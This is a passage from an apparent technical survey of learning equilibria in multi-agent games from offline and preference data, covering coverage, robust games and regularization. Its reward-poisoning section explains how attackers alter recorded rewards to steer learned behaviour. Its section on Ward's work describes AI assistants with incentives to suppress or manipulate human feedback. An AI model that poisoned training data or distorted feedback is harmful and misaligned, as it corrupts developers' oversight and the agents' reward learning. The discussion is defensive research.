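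Cui and Du prove that unilateral coverage is sufficient in two-player zero-sum Markov games and that no weaker condition is. Their proof uses two four-outcome games that differ in only one payoff. If the data lack the outcome with that payoff, any method leaves a Nash gap of at least 0.25 in one of the games, however often the other three outcomes appear.

With unilateral coverage, their algorithm reaches a Nash gap of at most about

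√(C·S·A·B·H³/N),

where S is the number of states, A and B are the numbers of actions of the two players, H is the number of steps and N is the number of recorded games. The coefficient C measures how thinly the data cover the deviations. It is the largest ratio between how often a state and joint action occur under some unilateral deviation and how often they occur in the data. With one state and ten actions per player, data spread evenly over the 19 outcomes that matter give C = 19, and data spread evenly over all 100 outcomes give C = 100. The second dataset therefore has to be about five times as large for the same guarantee.

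A reward model also generalises from outcomes in the data to similar ones. Zhong, Xiong and colleagues (2022), in *Pessimistic Minimax Value Iteration*, analyse zero-sum games in which rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of known features. Instead of counting outcomes, they use *relative uncertainty*, which measures how well the data determine the values of an equilibrium and of every deviation from it by a single player. They prove that low relative uncertainty is necessary and sufficient for learning an equilibrium from few samples.

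The cooperation game shows how features can help. An agent receives t if it cooperates, plus 1 − t if the other agent cooperates. From data on mutual cooperation and mutual defection, a developer can learn only that these two parts add up to 1. A developer who knows that the payoff is a sum of these two parts can find t from one more outcome, in which only one agent defects, and can then calculate the payoffs in the remaining outcome.

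Preference data add another requirement, because comparisons reveal only differences between rewards. Zhang and colleagues therefore measure coverage by the differences between the pieces of behaviour that annotators compared. If each outcome has its own reward, annotators must have compared every deviation with the equilibrium, directly or through a chain of other comparisons, so including every deviation in the dataset isn't enough.

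Annotators may also have to compare the same two outcomes many times. In the cooperation game, an agent gains 0.01 by cooperating, so under the Bradley–Terry formula, annotators would prefer the better outcome 50.25% of the time. It takes about 160,000 comparisons of these two outcomes before a difference of 0.01 is two standard errors from zero. Coverage conditions guarantee that enough data will reveal the agents' incentives, but weak incentives can require a very large dataset.

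### Scoring policies low and deviations high

An algorithm can use unilateral coverage by being pessimistic about what the agents get and optimistic about what they could get by deviating. For each set of strategies, it computes

- a low estimate of each agent's payoff, using the lowest rewards that are consistent with the data
- a high estimate of what the agent could get by changing its strategy alone, using the highest rewards that are consistent with the data.

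The algorithm estimates the Nash gap by summing the difference between the high and low estimates over all agents. It returns the strategies with the smallest estimated gap.

To see why this works, suppose that the data determine payoffs to within w at an equilibrium π* and at every unilateral deviation from it. The high estimates there are at most 2w too high, and the low estimates are at most 2w too low. With n agents, the estimated gap of π* is therefore at most 4nw. For the strategies π̂ that the algorithm returns,

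true gap of π̂ ≤ estimated gap of π̂ ≤ estimated gap of π* ≤ 4nw.

The first step holds because the estimated gap is never too low. For two agents and w = 0.02, the guarantee is 0.16. The 2ε transfer theorem gives 0.08 for an error of 0.02 but requires accurate payoffs for every outcome.

In the aisle game, suppose the data contain nothing about the outcome where robot 1 waits and robot 2 goes, but are accurate to within 0.02 for every other outcome. If the estimates happen to be exactly right, the equilibrium where robot 1 goes first has an estimated gap of 0.08. The other equilibrium has an estimated gap of 2, because each robot's payoff there could be anything from 0 to 1. The algorithm therefore lets robot 1 go first. A developer who decides which behaviour to record is also selecting an equilibrium, perhaps without noticing.

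An outcome can meet the guarantee and still have low welfare. Suppose the estimates in the cooperation game are those of the learned game, and the developer correctly allows for errors of up to 0.02. The estimated gap is then 0.10 for mutual cooperation and 0.08 for mutual defection, so the algorithm chooses defection. The true Nash gap of mutual defection is 0.02, well within the guarantee, but welfare is 0 instead of 2.

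In games with many steps, these algorithms work backwards from the last step, subtracting or adding a bonus that shrinks as the amount of data grows. Cui and Du's fast method for two-player zero-sum games solves one game with low payoff estimates to find player 1's strategy and another with high payoff estimates to find player 2's. For other games, Cui and Du's *Provably Efficient Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning via Strategy-wise Bonus* (2022) assigns a bonus to a whole strategy instead of to each joint action. The bonus is convex in the deviating agent's strategy, so the deviation with the highest estimate can always be one without randomisation, and the algorithm has fewer deviations to check.

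Zhang and colleagues adapt this method to preference data. They fit a reward function for each agent, find the range of reward functions consistent with the comparisons, and use the ends of this range for the low and high estimates. They prove that unilateral coverage is sufficient for this to work, but note that the algorithm is too slow for practical use because it has to search all joint policies.

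### When fewer deviations are enough

Unilateral coverage is necessary in the worst case, but many games need less. Zhang, Bai and Jiang (2023), in *Offline Learning in Markov Games with General Function Approximation*, extend the low-and-high method to general families of value functions, which could include neural networks. For each policy, they keep all the functions that agree well enough with the data and take the highest and lowest values they predict. Their bound depends mainly on the coverage of the equilibrium and of the deviation that looks best under the high estimates, rather than on the deviation with the worst coverage. If the deviation that looks best has poor coverage, the bound can use a better-covered one instead, with an extra term for how much less attractive that one looks.

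Their example is a zero-sum game with three actions per player in which either player would lose 0.25 by deviating from the equilibrium. Suppose the equilibrium makes up half of the data and each unilateral deviation only 0.1%. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the usual analysis requires 10 million samples for a Nash gap of 0.01 because every deviation must be estimated precisely. Their analysis requires only about 20,000. The first thousand or so show that the deviations are bad, and the rest are needed only to make the equilibrium estimate precise.

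The saving depends on the equilibrium margin, which is 0.25 in this example. It takes little data to rule out a deviation that lowers an agent's reward by 0.25, but much more to rule out one that lowers it by 0.01. An equilibrium with a large margin is therefore easier to learn and harder for reward errors to remove.

### Experiments with preference data

Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of coverage in four simulated environments. They trained expert agents, saved less skilled versions from earlier in training as "rookies", and recorded how different combinations of agents behaved. In place of human annotators, they used a Bradley–Terry model applied to the true returns. Within each environment, they changed the mixture of recorded runs but kept the total number the same (960 in Overcooked, a game about two cooks in a shared kitchen). The table gives the average return of the trained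 agents in two of the environments. In Reference, each of two agents has to reach a landmark that only the other agent knows.

| Dataset | All experts : experts with one rookie : all rookies : random agents | Reference | Overcooked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversified | 1 : 1 : 1 : 1 | −18.9 | 239 |
| Mix-Unilateral | 2 : 1 : 0 : 1 | −18.8 | 222 |
| Mix-Expert | 3 : 0 : 0 : 1 | −18.8 | 35 |
| Pure-Expert | 4 : 0 : 0 : 0 | −29.0 | 3 |

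Expert-only data were the worst in both environments. This is partly because comparisons carry little information when all the recorded runs are about equally good, which is true outside games too. In Reference, such data made the reward model's predictions almost useless. Adding random behaviour was enough to fix this in Reference, but not in Overcooked.

Comparing Mix-Expert with Mix-Unilateral tests the theory more directly. In Overcooked, replacing a quarter of the data with runs in which one agent was a rookie raised the return from 35 to 222, and from 50 to 215 with a different learning algorithm. But it made no difference in Reference or in Spread, where agents have to cover landmarks without colliding. In Tag, where predators chase a prey, the share of expert data mattered more than variety. The evidence that data on deviations help therefore comes mainly from Overcooked.

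All the agents also maximised the sum of the learned rewards, so the experiments tested teamwork, not agents with competing interests. The researchers measured returns, not Nash gaps, and a rookie's mistakes are only a small sample of possible deviations.

Pessimism mattered at least as much as coverage. The practical method replaces the low and high estimates with a simpler penalty on joint actions that are rare in the data. Agents trained on the most varied Overcooked dataset had a return of 0 without the penalty, 150 with a moderate penalty and 239 with a penalty ten times as strong.

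Zhang and colleagues also found that reward models trained on whole runs tend to assign most of the reward to a few steps, since comparisons of totals don't show which steps were good. They added a term to the training objective that discourages sudden changes in reward from one step to the next. The term improved results in Reference but was unnecessary in Overcooked, where agents trained without it reached 240.

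### Corrupted comparisons

Some of the comparisons may be false, because annotators were careless or because someone tampered with them. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026), in *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*, suppose that an attacker sees the whole dataset and can change a share κ of it in any way. They fit the reward models with a method that withstands some false data, and then minimise an estimated Nash gap as before. With unlimited data, the remaining Nash gap grows

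- almost in proportion to Hnκ under uniform coverage
- in proportion to H^2.5·n·d^0.75·√κ under unilateral coverage.

H is the number of steps, n the number of agents, and d the number of features that determine the rewards. Both bounds also grow as coverage decreases.

For κ = 1%, √κ is 10%. If we ignore all other factors, the Nash gap in a one-step game with two agents is about 0.02 under uniform coverage and 0.2 under unilateral coverage. Cleaning the data until only 0.01% is false reduces the first figure by a factor of about 100, but the second only by a factor of 10.

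The bounds are much weaker for longer interactions. With two agents, ten steps and one feature, H^2.5·n·√κ is 63, which is more than the largest possible Nash gap of 20 when rewards lie between 0 and 1. To reduce 63 to 1, κ would have to be about 2.5 in a million. The full theorem for uniform coverage also multiplies the error from the reward models by e^H, which is about 22,000 for ten steps. These are upper limits for the worst possible tampering, and ordinary annotator mistakes may do far less harm.

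The bounds depend on κ in the same way as for a single agent. According to Nika and colleagues, a linear dependence is the best possible for one agent under uniform coverage, and known single-agent methods also have an error proportional to √κ when coverage is weaker. Nobody knows whether √κ can be improved. In these bounds, interaction adds a factor of n, from summing over agents, and also requires the data to cover deviations.

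But meeting that need can leave very little data on each deviation. If a dataset is spread evenly over the 46 outcomes that matter for five agents with ten actions each, each outcome makes up 2.2% of it. An attacker who controls 1% of the dataset could then falsify almost half of the data on one tempting deviation. If the dataset covered all 100,000 outcomes evenly, the same attacker could falsify all the data on 1,000 of them. The theorem for uniform coverage therefore requires a coverage coefficient of at least 5κ, so it doesn't apply if there is too little data on some features.

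Finding a Nash equilibrium in this way also takes too much computation for general games, so Nika and colleagues give a faster algorithm that finds an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium instead. Its error is also proportional to √κ, plus a term that shrinks as the algorithm runs longer.

### Reward poisoning

*Reward-Poisoning Attacks on Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, McMahan and colleagues, 2022) studies an outside attacker who changes the recorded rewards before the agents learn from them. The attacker chooses a target behaviour, which need not be an equilibrium of the true game, and makes it dominant in the learned game. Each agent can then conclude from its own rewards alone that its part of the target is best.

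Wu and colleagues show that such an attack can require much smaller changes to the rewards than separate attacks on each agent. In one of their examples, an action always gives an agent a reward 1 higher than its alternative, but both actions give higher rewards when the other agent cooperates. An attacker who ignores the other agent sees rewards of 3 and 1 for the first action and 2 and 0 for the second. The first action doesn't look clearly better, so the attacker changes rewards that already have the desired effect.

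How much tampering an attack requires also depends on the agents' incentives in the true game. An attacker who wants to do the most damage with the least tampering would look for actions like those in the cooperation game, which barely affect the agent's own reward but greatly affect others.

Agents that allow for uncertainty in their data are also vulnerable, because the attacker can make the target dominant in every game consistent with the altered data. This guarantee requires data on every joint action. If one is missing, the attacker cannot be sure of controlling every learning method. Deliberately leaving out data would be a risky defence, because developers may be unable to find an equilibrium if the data lack some of the unilateral deviations from it. Wu and colleagues knew of no defences for this setting in 2022, and the bounds by Nika and colleagues are a first step for preference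 data. A well-meaning operator could use the attacker's method to make cooperation dominant.

### Agents that distort feedback

One of the agents can also be the source of false feedback. *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios* (Ward, 2022) considers two people, each with an AI assistant. The assistants produce two types of vaccine, and the people disagree about the best mix. Each assistant learns what its own user wants from what that user says. If one assistant can stop the other user from giving feedback, it may have a reason to do so, because the other assistant will then learn a different reward and produce a different mix.

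Ward proposes training the assistants to assume that all people want similar things. The first assistant can then learn about its own user's preferences from what the other user says, so it has a reason to listen. For example, if silencing the other user is worth 0.1 to the assistant and the information is worth 0.3, the assistant will not silence them.

In a comment on Ward's post, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah objected that this works only until the assistant has learned all it can about its own user. After that, the information is worth nothing, and silencing the other user still gains the assistant 0.1. Shah was also wary of giving agents an assumption that may be false. Ward had raised both problems in the post and replied that keeping the assistants uncertain for longer might help, for example by modelling preferences as changing over time.

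Ward also shows that if a manipulator can make a person behave in any way, and its choice does not depend on what that person wants, the person's behaviour, including their feedback, is no evidence of their preferences. Even if no manipulation takes place, other agents lose information as long as they can't rule it out. The corruption bounds don't help here, because they require less than half of the data to be false.

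### Inferring payoffs from play

A developer without reliable comparisons might instead try to infer payoffs from how existing agents behave. Barbara, Poiani and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games*, study how many observations this takes when two players repeatedly play the same equilibrium of an unknown game. Even perfect knowledge of the players' strategies does not determine the payoffs. For example, a game where every payoff is zero is consistent with any behaviour. Barbara and colleagues therefore estimate the set of all payoff tables for which the observed strategies are an equilibrium.

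If the players are in an exact equilibrium, no fixed number of observations is always enough to work out which payoffs are possible. A player who never takes an action may consider it much worse than the alternative, while a player who takes it once in a billion rounds must be exactly indifferent between the two, because otherwise the player would never take it. The two players' behaviour looks the same in any realistic dataset, but their sets of possible payoffs are very different. The problem becomes solvable if the players take every action they use with at least some minimum probability.

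It is also solvable if the players are only in an approximate equilibrium with slack α, since rare actions then reveal less about payoffs. Suppose each player has k actions, and the developer wants to estimate the set to within a distance ρ with probability 1 − δ. For small ρ, the necessary number of observations is proportional to

(k + log(1/δ))/(ρ²α).

With ten actions, ρ = 0.1 and δ = 5%, this is about 130,000 for α = 0.01 and 1.3 million for α = 0.001. Barbara and colleagues proved that a simple method achieves this rate and that no method can improve on it by more than a constant factor. The simple method estimates the players' strategies from how often they take each action, then returns every payoff table that fits those strategies.

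The developer still has to choose one table from the set, and agents trained on it may behave badly in the true game. Barbara and colleagues cite Freihaut and Ramponi's warning that, without further assumptions such as a unique equilibrium, new equilibria computed from inferred payoffs can perform arbitrarily badly.

A developer can learn especially little about externalities from watching agents play. Adding to agent 1's payoff an amount that depends only on agent 2's action changes neither agent 1's incentives nor the game's equilibria. If two agents always cooperate in the cooperation game, the developer can infer that cooperating doesn't lower their own payoffs, but they would behave the same way whether each agent's cooperation added 0.99, 0 or −5 to the other's payoff. To learn how much the agents' actions help or harm others, a developer has to ask the people affected or measure the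 effects directly.

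## Planning for the worst payoffs: robust-optimization formulations

Comparisons and observed behaviour often fit many payoff tables. A developer can make each agent cautious, so that it chooses the strategy with the best worst-case payoff across the tables it considers possible. For a single agent, this limits the loss to twice the uncertainty about the best action. In a game, other agents respond to that caution and may be cautious themselves.

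### Robust games

Aghassi and Bertsimas introduced *robust games* in 2006. Each agent i has an *uncertainty set* Uᵢ, which contains every payoff function it regards as possible. Its worst-case payoff from the strategies s is

ρᵢ(s) = the minimum of u(s) over all u in Uᵢ,

where u(s) is the average payoff if the agents randomise. In a *robust-optimization equilibrium*, no agent can raise its worst-case payoff by changing its strategy alone. This is simply a Nash equilibrium of the game with payoffs ρᵢ. Robustness here means planning for the worst case, whereas Kajii and Morris used the word for equilibria that survive doubt.

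Suppose a contractor's agent can do a job or skip it, and a client's agent can check the work or not. The client pays the contractor 1 unless a check shows that the contractor skipped the job. Doing the job costs the contractor 0.4 and is worth 2 to the client, and checking costs the client 0.2. In the only equilibrium, the client checks 40% of the time and the contractor skips the job 20% of the time.

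If both costs could be up to 0.1 higher or lower than estimated, cautious agents plan for a cost of 0.5 for doing the job and 0.3 for checking it. The client then checks 50% of the time and the contractor skips the job 30% of the time. The contractor skips more often because the client plans for a higher checking cost, so checking is worthwhile only when a skipped job is more likely. If the original estimates were right, the client's average payoff falls from 0.60 to 0.45 and the contractor's from 0.60 to 0.57.

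*Distributionally Robust Games with Risk-Averse Players* (Loizou, 2016) compares robust games with the older *Bayesian games*, in which the agents know how probable each payoff table is and maximise their average payoff. If each cost is equally likely to be anywhere in its range, the averages are still 0.4 and 0.2, so the Bayesian equilibrium is the same as the original one. Robust games don't need probabilities, so they suit reward models that give no measure of their own uncertainty.

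An *ex post equilibrium* is stricter, because it must be a Nash equilibrium under every possible payoff table. The inspection game has none, since the client would have to check exactly 30% of the time for one table and exactly 50% for another. Aghassi's thesis, *Robust optimization, game theory, and variational inequalities*, points out that a robust-optimization equilibrium is guaranteed to exist. In a finite game with closed and bounded uncertainty sets, this is because the minimum of several straight-line functions is concave. An agent that is indifferent between two strategies therefore never does worse by mixing them, and Nash's existence proof still works.

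Every ex post equilibrium is also a robust-optimization equilibrium. If the learned payoffs are off by at most ε, an equilibrium without randomisation is an ex post equilibrium whenever its margin in the learned game is at least 2ε. A developer who can create such a margin, for example with a bonus for cooperating, doesn't need the agents to be cautious.

Robust equilibria are easier to compute when the uncertainty sets are *polyhedra*, which means that a finite list of linear inequalities describes them. For any given strategies, the worst payoff table is then at one of the polyhedron's corners. An agent can find its best response by maximising a number z that is no larger than its average payoff at any corner. This is a linear program, which computers can solve quickly. Each agent's optimality conditions contain products of its own variables with the other agents' probabilities. Combining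 all the agents' conditions gives a system of equations and inequalities whose solutions are the robust equilibria. Checking a proposed equilibrium is easy, but finding all of them can be very hard.

### Equal uncertainty changes nothing

The simplest uncertainty set allows every learned payoff to be wrong by up to ε, independently of the others. Let p(a) be the probability of the joint action a and û(a) an agent's learned payoff from it. The worst case is that every payoff is ε too high, so

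ρ = Σ p(a)(û(a) − ε) = Σ p(a)û(a) − ε,

because the probabilities add up to 1. Caution therefore subtracts the same ε from every strategy. Best responses and equilibria stay exactly as they were.

In the cooperation game, the reward errors made defecting look better by 0.01. If cautious agents allow for an error of 0.02, their worst-case payoff falls from 1 to 0.98 for mutual cooperation and from 1.01 to 0.99 for defecting on a cooperator. Defecting still looks better by 0.01 whether the other agent cooperates or defects, so both agents defect and each loses 1 compared with mutual cooperation.

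The same holds in a Markov game if only the rewards are uncertain and the interaction goes on forever, because every policy then loses ε/(1−γ). But if an agent can leave for a reward it knows to be 0, an ε of 0.02 will make it leave even when staying earns 0.01 per step, because it plans for −0.01. Negotiating agents that plan for the worst payoff in every round could therefore break off talks early.

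### Familiar outcomes sustain themselves

In practice, a reward model's estimates are more certain for outcomes that are common in its data. Let w(a) be the largest error that an agent allows for at outcome a. A cautious agent acts as if its payoffs were û(a) − w(a), so w can change the agent's choices only if it differs between outcomes.

Suppose the data for the learned version of the cooperation game consist mostly of mutual cooperation, so the agents allow for a reward error of 0.02 there and 0.10 elsewhere. In the worst case, cooperating with a cooperator is then worth 0.98 and defecting on one is worth 0.91. Planning for the worst case therefore makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium again, which undoes the harm from the reward errors.

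Planning for the worst payoffs can have the opposite effect when the data are different. Suppose the reward model's estimates are exactly right, so cooperating is better by 0.01, but the data consist mostly of mutual defection. These are agent 1's worst-case payoffs.

| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 cooperates | 0.90 | −0.09 |
| Agent 1 defects | 0.89 | −0.02 |

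Mutual defection is now an equilibrium, although cooperating is dominant in the true game and the reward model contains no errors. Mutual cooperation is also an equilibrium, but an agent will cooperate only if it expects the other to cooperate more than 87.5% of the time. Agents that start by defecting are therefore likely to keep defecting.

A robust equilibrium does limit what each agent could gain alone. Let e be an equilibrium outcome without randomisation and d the outcome after one agent's deviation. Since the agent's worst-case payoff is no higher at d than at e,

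u(d) − u(e) ≤ û(d) + w(d) − û(e) + w(e) ≤ 2w(d).

This resembles the single-agent result, but the uncertainty that matters now is about the best deviation from the equilibrium the agents reach. Data on good behaviour towards a cooperative partner do not help if the agents end up defecting. Cautious agents tend to settle on outcomes whose alternatives are unknown. The gap-minimising methods for offline data avoid these outcomes because they use high estimates for deviations instead of low ones.

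### How caution affects coordination

Caution can also act as a bias that all agents share. In the effort model, an agent may be unsure by up to w about a, the value of a unit of effort. Its uncertainty about its payoff then grows with its effort, so it plans for a value of a − w. When every agent does this, the effect is the same as if all the reward models underestimated a by w. Payoffs fall if the agents' efforts are complements and rise if they are substitutes.

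This matters most in large groups with complementary actions. In the earlier example with 100 agents and b = 0.9, independent errors typically shifted the average effort by only about 0.01. If every agent also plans for an a that is 0.02 lower (twice the errors' standard deviation), their caution acts like the shared error that separate reward models were meant to avoid, and the average effort falls by a further 0.2.

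Agents that plan for the worst payoffs may abandon a joint project if its reward is uncertain and the reward for staying out is not. In the investment game with θ = 0.6, an agent should invest if it thinks the other will invest with a probability above 40%. If it allows for an error of 0.15 in the rewards from investing, this threshold rises to 55%. Both investing is still an equilibrium, but an agent that thinks the other is equally likely to invest or stay out would now stay out.

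In other cases, caution helps. In the mixed equilibrium of the aisle game, each warehouse robot goes half the time, and welfare is 1. If the robots are unsure only about the payoff from both going and allow for an error of 0.3, each goes 36% of the time in the new mixed equilibrium. They block each other less often, and welfare rises to 1.13, still below the 1.4 from taking turns.

### More caution, more equilibria

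In *Insights on the Theory of Robust Games*, Crespi, Radi and Rocca (2020) examined how equilibria change as uncertainty grows. They start from a *nominal game* without uncertainty and widen the uncertainty sets around it in proportion to a level δ between 0 and 1. An agent's *opportunity cost of uncertainty* is the nominal payoff it gives up by playing its cautious action instead of its best response, with the other agents' actions fixed.

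They prove that every robust equilibrium is an approximate equilibrium of the nominal game, with slack exactly equal to the largest opportunity cost. In the inspection game the slack is 0.05, the amount the client could gain by always checking. If payoffs are linear or concave in the uncertain parameters, an upper bound on the slack shrinks to zero in proportion to δ. Conversely, every approximate equilibrium of the nominal game is a robust equilibrium for some choice of uncertainty sets. So a developer who knows only that agents are cautious can predict very little about what they will do.

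Crespi and colleagues also give conditions under which a robust equilibrium moves continuously to a Nash equilibrium of the nominal game as δ goes to zero. This happens if the robust game has only one equilibrium at every lower level of uncertainty and each agent's payoff is strictly concave in its own action.

More uncertainty can create new equilibria. In one of the paper's examples, two agents each choose an action between 0 and 1.8. An agent's payoff is (1 + α(1−x) − y)x, where x is its own action and y is the other's. The nominal value of α is 0.6, and at full uncertainty α can be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.8. The nominal game has one equilibrium and the fully uncertain game has seven. The table shows these equilibria, leaving out three mirror images, and gives the payoffs if α is in fact 0.6.

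| | Actions | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal game | 0.73 and 0.73 | 0.32 and 0.32 |
| Robust game | 0.92 and 0.92 | 0.12 and 0.12 |
| | 1 and 0.5 | 0.50 and 0.15 |
| | 1.09 and 0.06 | 0.97 and 0.03 |
| | 1.125 and 0 | 1.04 and 0 |

The worst α depends on what the agent does: a low α is worst if it chooses an x below 1, and a high α is worst if it chooses an x above 1. At x = 1, α has no effect, so an agent that plans for the worst case chooses exactly 1 for a wide range of the other agent's actions. When an agent plans for an α of 0.1, its payoff curve is so flat that it lowers its action by 5 for every unit by which the other raises its own, compared with 0.83 in the nominal game. Small errors in marginal rewards can move the nominal game's equilibrium only slightly because that game is strongly monotone, but planning for the worst case removes this protection.

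The extra equilibria exist only if δ is at least 0.2, which means that α could be as low as 0.5. When they appear, one has actions of 1 and 0.5, far from the symmetric equilibrium at about 0.75. As Crespi and colleagues warn, slightly misjudging how uncertain the agents are can therefore lead to a large error in predicting their actions.

They found similar effects in a *Cournot duopoly*, a standard model of two firms that each choose how much to produce. A firm's profit per unit is a − bq − γr, where q is its own output and r is its rival's. Both b and γ are uncertain, and the relevant worst cases lie on a line from a high b with a low γ to a low b with a high γ. Suppose a is 1, b ranges from 0.4 to 0.6 and γ ranges from 0.5 to 0.9. If both firms use the middle values, 0.5 and 0.7, there is only one equilibrium, in which each produces 0.59 and earns 0.17. If both firms plan for the worst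 case instead, there are also two equilibria in which one firm produces 0.77 and the other 0.38. These firms earn 0.27 and 0.10 respectively if the middle values are correct.

The worst case is a high b for a firm that produces a lot compared with its rival, and a high γ for one that produces little. The two are equally bad when the firm's output q is twice its rival's output r. For a range of rival outputs, the cautious firm therefore produces twice as much as its rival, so it produces more when its rival does. Without caution the firms' outputs are strategic substitutes, but caution makes them complements for one of the firms. The asymmetric equilibria disappear if the ranges for b and γ both shrink by more than a quarter.

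### Uncertain probabilities

In a *distributionally robust game*, agents don't know which probability distribution the payoffs come from, so they plan for the worst one in a set of possible distributions, called the *ambiguity set*. Loizou also lets agents be averse to risk. An agent with a risk level of 20%, for example, evaluates the average of the worst 20% of outcomes, a measure called *conditional value at risk*. A risk level of 100% gives the ordinary average.

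A developer could apply this measure to an ensemble of ten reward models. Suppose all ten score one offer at 0.5, while nine score another offer at 0.6 and one scores it at 0. The second offer has the higher average, 0.54. But an agent with a risk level of 20% compares the averages of each offer's two lowest scores, which are 0.5 for the first and 0.3 for the second, so it prefers the first.

Loizou proves that ordinary, Bayesian and robust games are all special cases of distributionally robust games. If risk-neutral agents know the average of every payoff, the game has the same equilibria as an ordinary game with those averages, however uncertain the rest of the distribution is, so disagreement within an ensemble of reward models has no effect. *Distributionally Robust Games* (2017) uses ambiguity sets based on a divergence, a measure of how different two distributions are, and also covers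 games with continuous actions. In all these models, the developer has to choose the set.

### Robustness and regularization

*Regularization* adds a strategy-dependent penalty to an agent's objective, usually to make learning more stable. McMahan, Artiglio and Xie (2024), in *Roping in Uncertainty*, prove that robust games with uncertain rewards have the same equilibria as corresponding regularized games. An agent's worst-case payoff is its nominal payoff minus a penalty determined by the shape of the uncertainty set.

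With equal and independent errors, the penalty is the constant ε. It is different if the errors share a limited budget. Suppose each agent in the cooperation game assumes that the squared errors in its four learned payoffs add up to at most 0.03². This covers the true game, which differs from the learned one by 0.02 in two payoffs. The penalty is then

0.03 · ‖π₁‖ · ‖π₂‖,

where π₁ and π₂ are the agents' strategies and ‖π‖ is the square root of the sum of squared probabilities. This length is 1 for an agent that always takes the same action and 0.71 for one that takes two actions equally often. Randomising lowers the penalty because no single large error can then affect all of the agent's payoff.

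Defecting still looks better by 0.01, but in the only equilibrium each agent now cooperates a third of the time, and welfare is 0.67 instead of 0. If the reward models had correctly scored cooperating as better by 0.01, the same caution would have reduced cooperation from 100% to two thirds and welfare from 2 to 1.33. A shared error budget moves the agents towards random behaviour, whichever action is better.

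McMahan and colleagues extend the equivalence to Markov games by working backwards from the last step. This requires the uncertainty sets to be *rectangular*, so the worst errors in one state and step do not restrict the errors in any other. A real reward model might overrate an agent's actions in some states and underrate them in others. Rectangular sets do not account for such patterns and allow all the worst errors to occur together.

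### What entropy regularization does

The best-known regularizer is *entropy*, which rewards an agent for spreading its probability over many actions. Agent i adds −τ Σ πᵢ(a) log πᵢ(a) to its payoff, where πᵢ(a) is its probability of taking action a and τ is the regularizer's strength. Its best response is then to take each action with probability proportional to e^(u/τ), where u is the action's average payoff against the other agents. A small change in payoffs therefore changes these probabilities only slightly, instead of switching the agent from one action to another.

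The table shows how often agents cooperate in the cooperation game.

| | True rewards | Learned rewards |
|---|---|---|
| No regularization | 100% | 0% |
| τ = 0.01 | 73% | 27% |
| τ = 0.1 | 52% | 48% |

Welfare is twice the probability of cooperating. With τ = 0.1, the reward errors lower welfare only from 1.05 to 0.95. But accurate agents without regularization would have a welfare of 2, so regularization lowers welfare by almost half even if the reward models are perfect.

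If the other agents' behaviour is held fixed, this bias reduces an agent's payoff by at most τ log k, where k is its number of actions, because the entropy term always lies between 0 and τ log k. A regularized equilibrium of the learned game is therefore an approximate equilibrium of the true game with slack 2ε + τ log k. For two actions, τ = 0.1 and ε = 0.02, the slack is about 0.11. As with the 2ε theorem, the bound does not include what agents lose through one another's behaviour.

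RLHF usually keeps a language model close to its starting policy μ with a closely related regularizer, the *KL penalty*, so agents trained this way already play a regularized game. The penalty is τ times the average of log(π(a)/μ(a)), which corresponds to planning for a reward model that overrates each action a by τ log(π(a)/μ(a)). The assumed error is therefore largest for the responses whose probability has risen by the largest factor. In the tilting example from the first section, the probability of the worthless response rose from 1% to 60% at a penalty strength of τ = 0.1. The assumed error for that response is 0.41, but the actual error was 1.

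Entropy doesn't always prevent jumps between equilibria. The aisle game still has three equilibria if τ is below 0.2, two of which favour one robot. With a larger τ, only the mixed equilibrium remains. Smoothing strong enough to remove the problem of selecting an equilibrium therefore also prevents the robots from coordinating, as in the coordination game of Gonzales and colleagues.

### Computing and learning cautious strategies

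Two-player zero-sum games lose some of their advantages when both players plan for their worst payoffs. Suppose both players estimate every payoff at 0. They are certain of this estimate when their actions match, but allow for an error of 1 when their actions differ. Each player then plans for a payoff of −1 from a mismatch, although they can't both lose in a zero-sum game. They behave as if playing a coordination game, with one equilibrium for each pair of matching actions and another in which they randomise.

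McMahan and colleagues use this effect to prove that finding a robust equilibrium is *PPAD-hard* even in one-shot, two-player zero-sum games with independent errors. It is therefore at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in any two-player game, for which nobody knows a fast general method. In their proof, the two players' worst cases can reproduce the payoffs of any two-player game. The problem becomes manageable if each player's penalty is a sum of two parts, one for each player's strategy. The opponent's part then doesn't affect a player's choice, and the game is zero-sum again. Entropy and KL penalties have this form, as do some common uncertainty sets.

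Learning these equilibria from samples adds a further cost. *Breaking the Curse of Multiagency in Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that earlier analyses of robust Markov games either required a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of agents, or allowed so little uncertainty that the result might not be robust enough. Even without any caution, learning a Nash equilibrium of a general Markov game can take exponentially many samples. For coarse correlated equilibria, a method called V-learning needs a number proportional to

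H⁶·S·A/α²,

where H is the number of steps, S the number of states, α the slack and A the number of actions of the agent that has the most. For five agents with ten actions each, A is only 10, although there are 100,000 joint actions.

More recent work considers harder settings. *Sample-Efficient Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Online Interaction* (2025) studies agents that learn by interacting with their environment. *Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games* (2026) addresses state spaces too large to list, where values must be estimated from features. It describes methods for ordinary Markov games that avoid exponential scaling with the number of agents by giving each agent its own linear model. In Markov potential games, agents can even learn Nash equilibria without this scaling.

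A developer can also improve the learned model instead of making the agents cautious. In *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) note that methods based on worst-case transitions often need a known uncertainty set, which a developer with a learned model doesn't have. They train a simulator against an opponent that searches for the policy for which the simulator's value estimate is furthest off. The opponent is a reinforcement learning agent whose reward is an estimate of the simulator's error at each step. In their experiments on control tasks, this reduced prediction errors in the regions that matter for policies by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2.

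Dann and colleagues study a single agent, but their objective can also be used with the 2ε theorem. If a search over all joint policies shows that no agent's total reward is misjudged by more than ε, then every equilibrium of the learned game has a slack of at most 2ε in the true game. The search would have to include joint policies that the agents never use in equilibrium.

### What agents know about one another's caution

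Robust games usually assume that agents know a lot about one another. Loizou explicitly assumes that all agents know the ambiguity set and one another's attitudes to risk, and know that the others do too. This assumption is plausible if one operator trains all the agents. For it to hold between separate firms, they would have to reveal how uncertain their reward models are about each outcome, which would also reveal what data they have.

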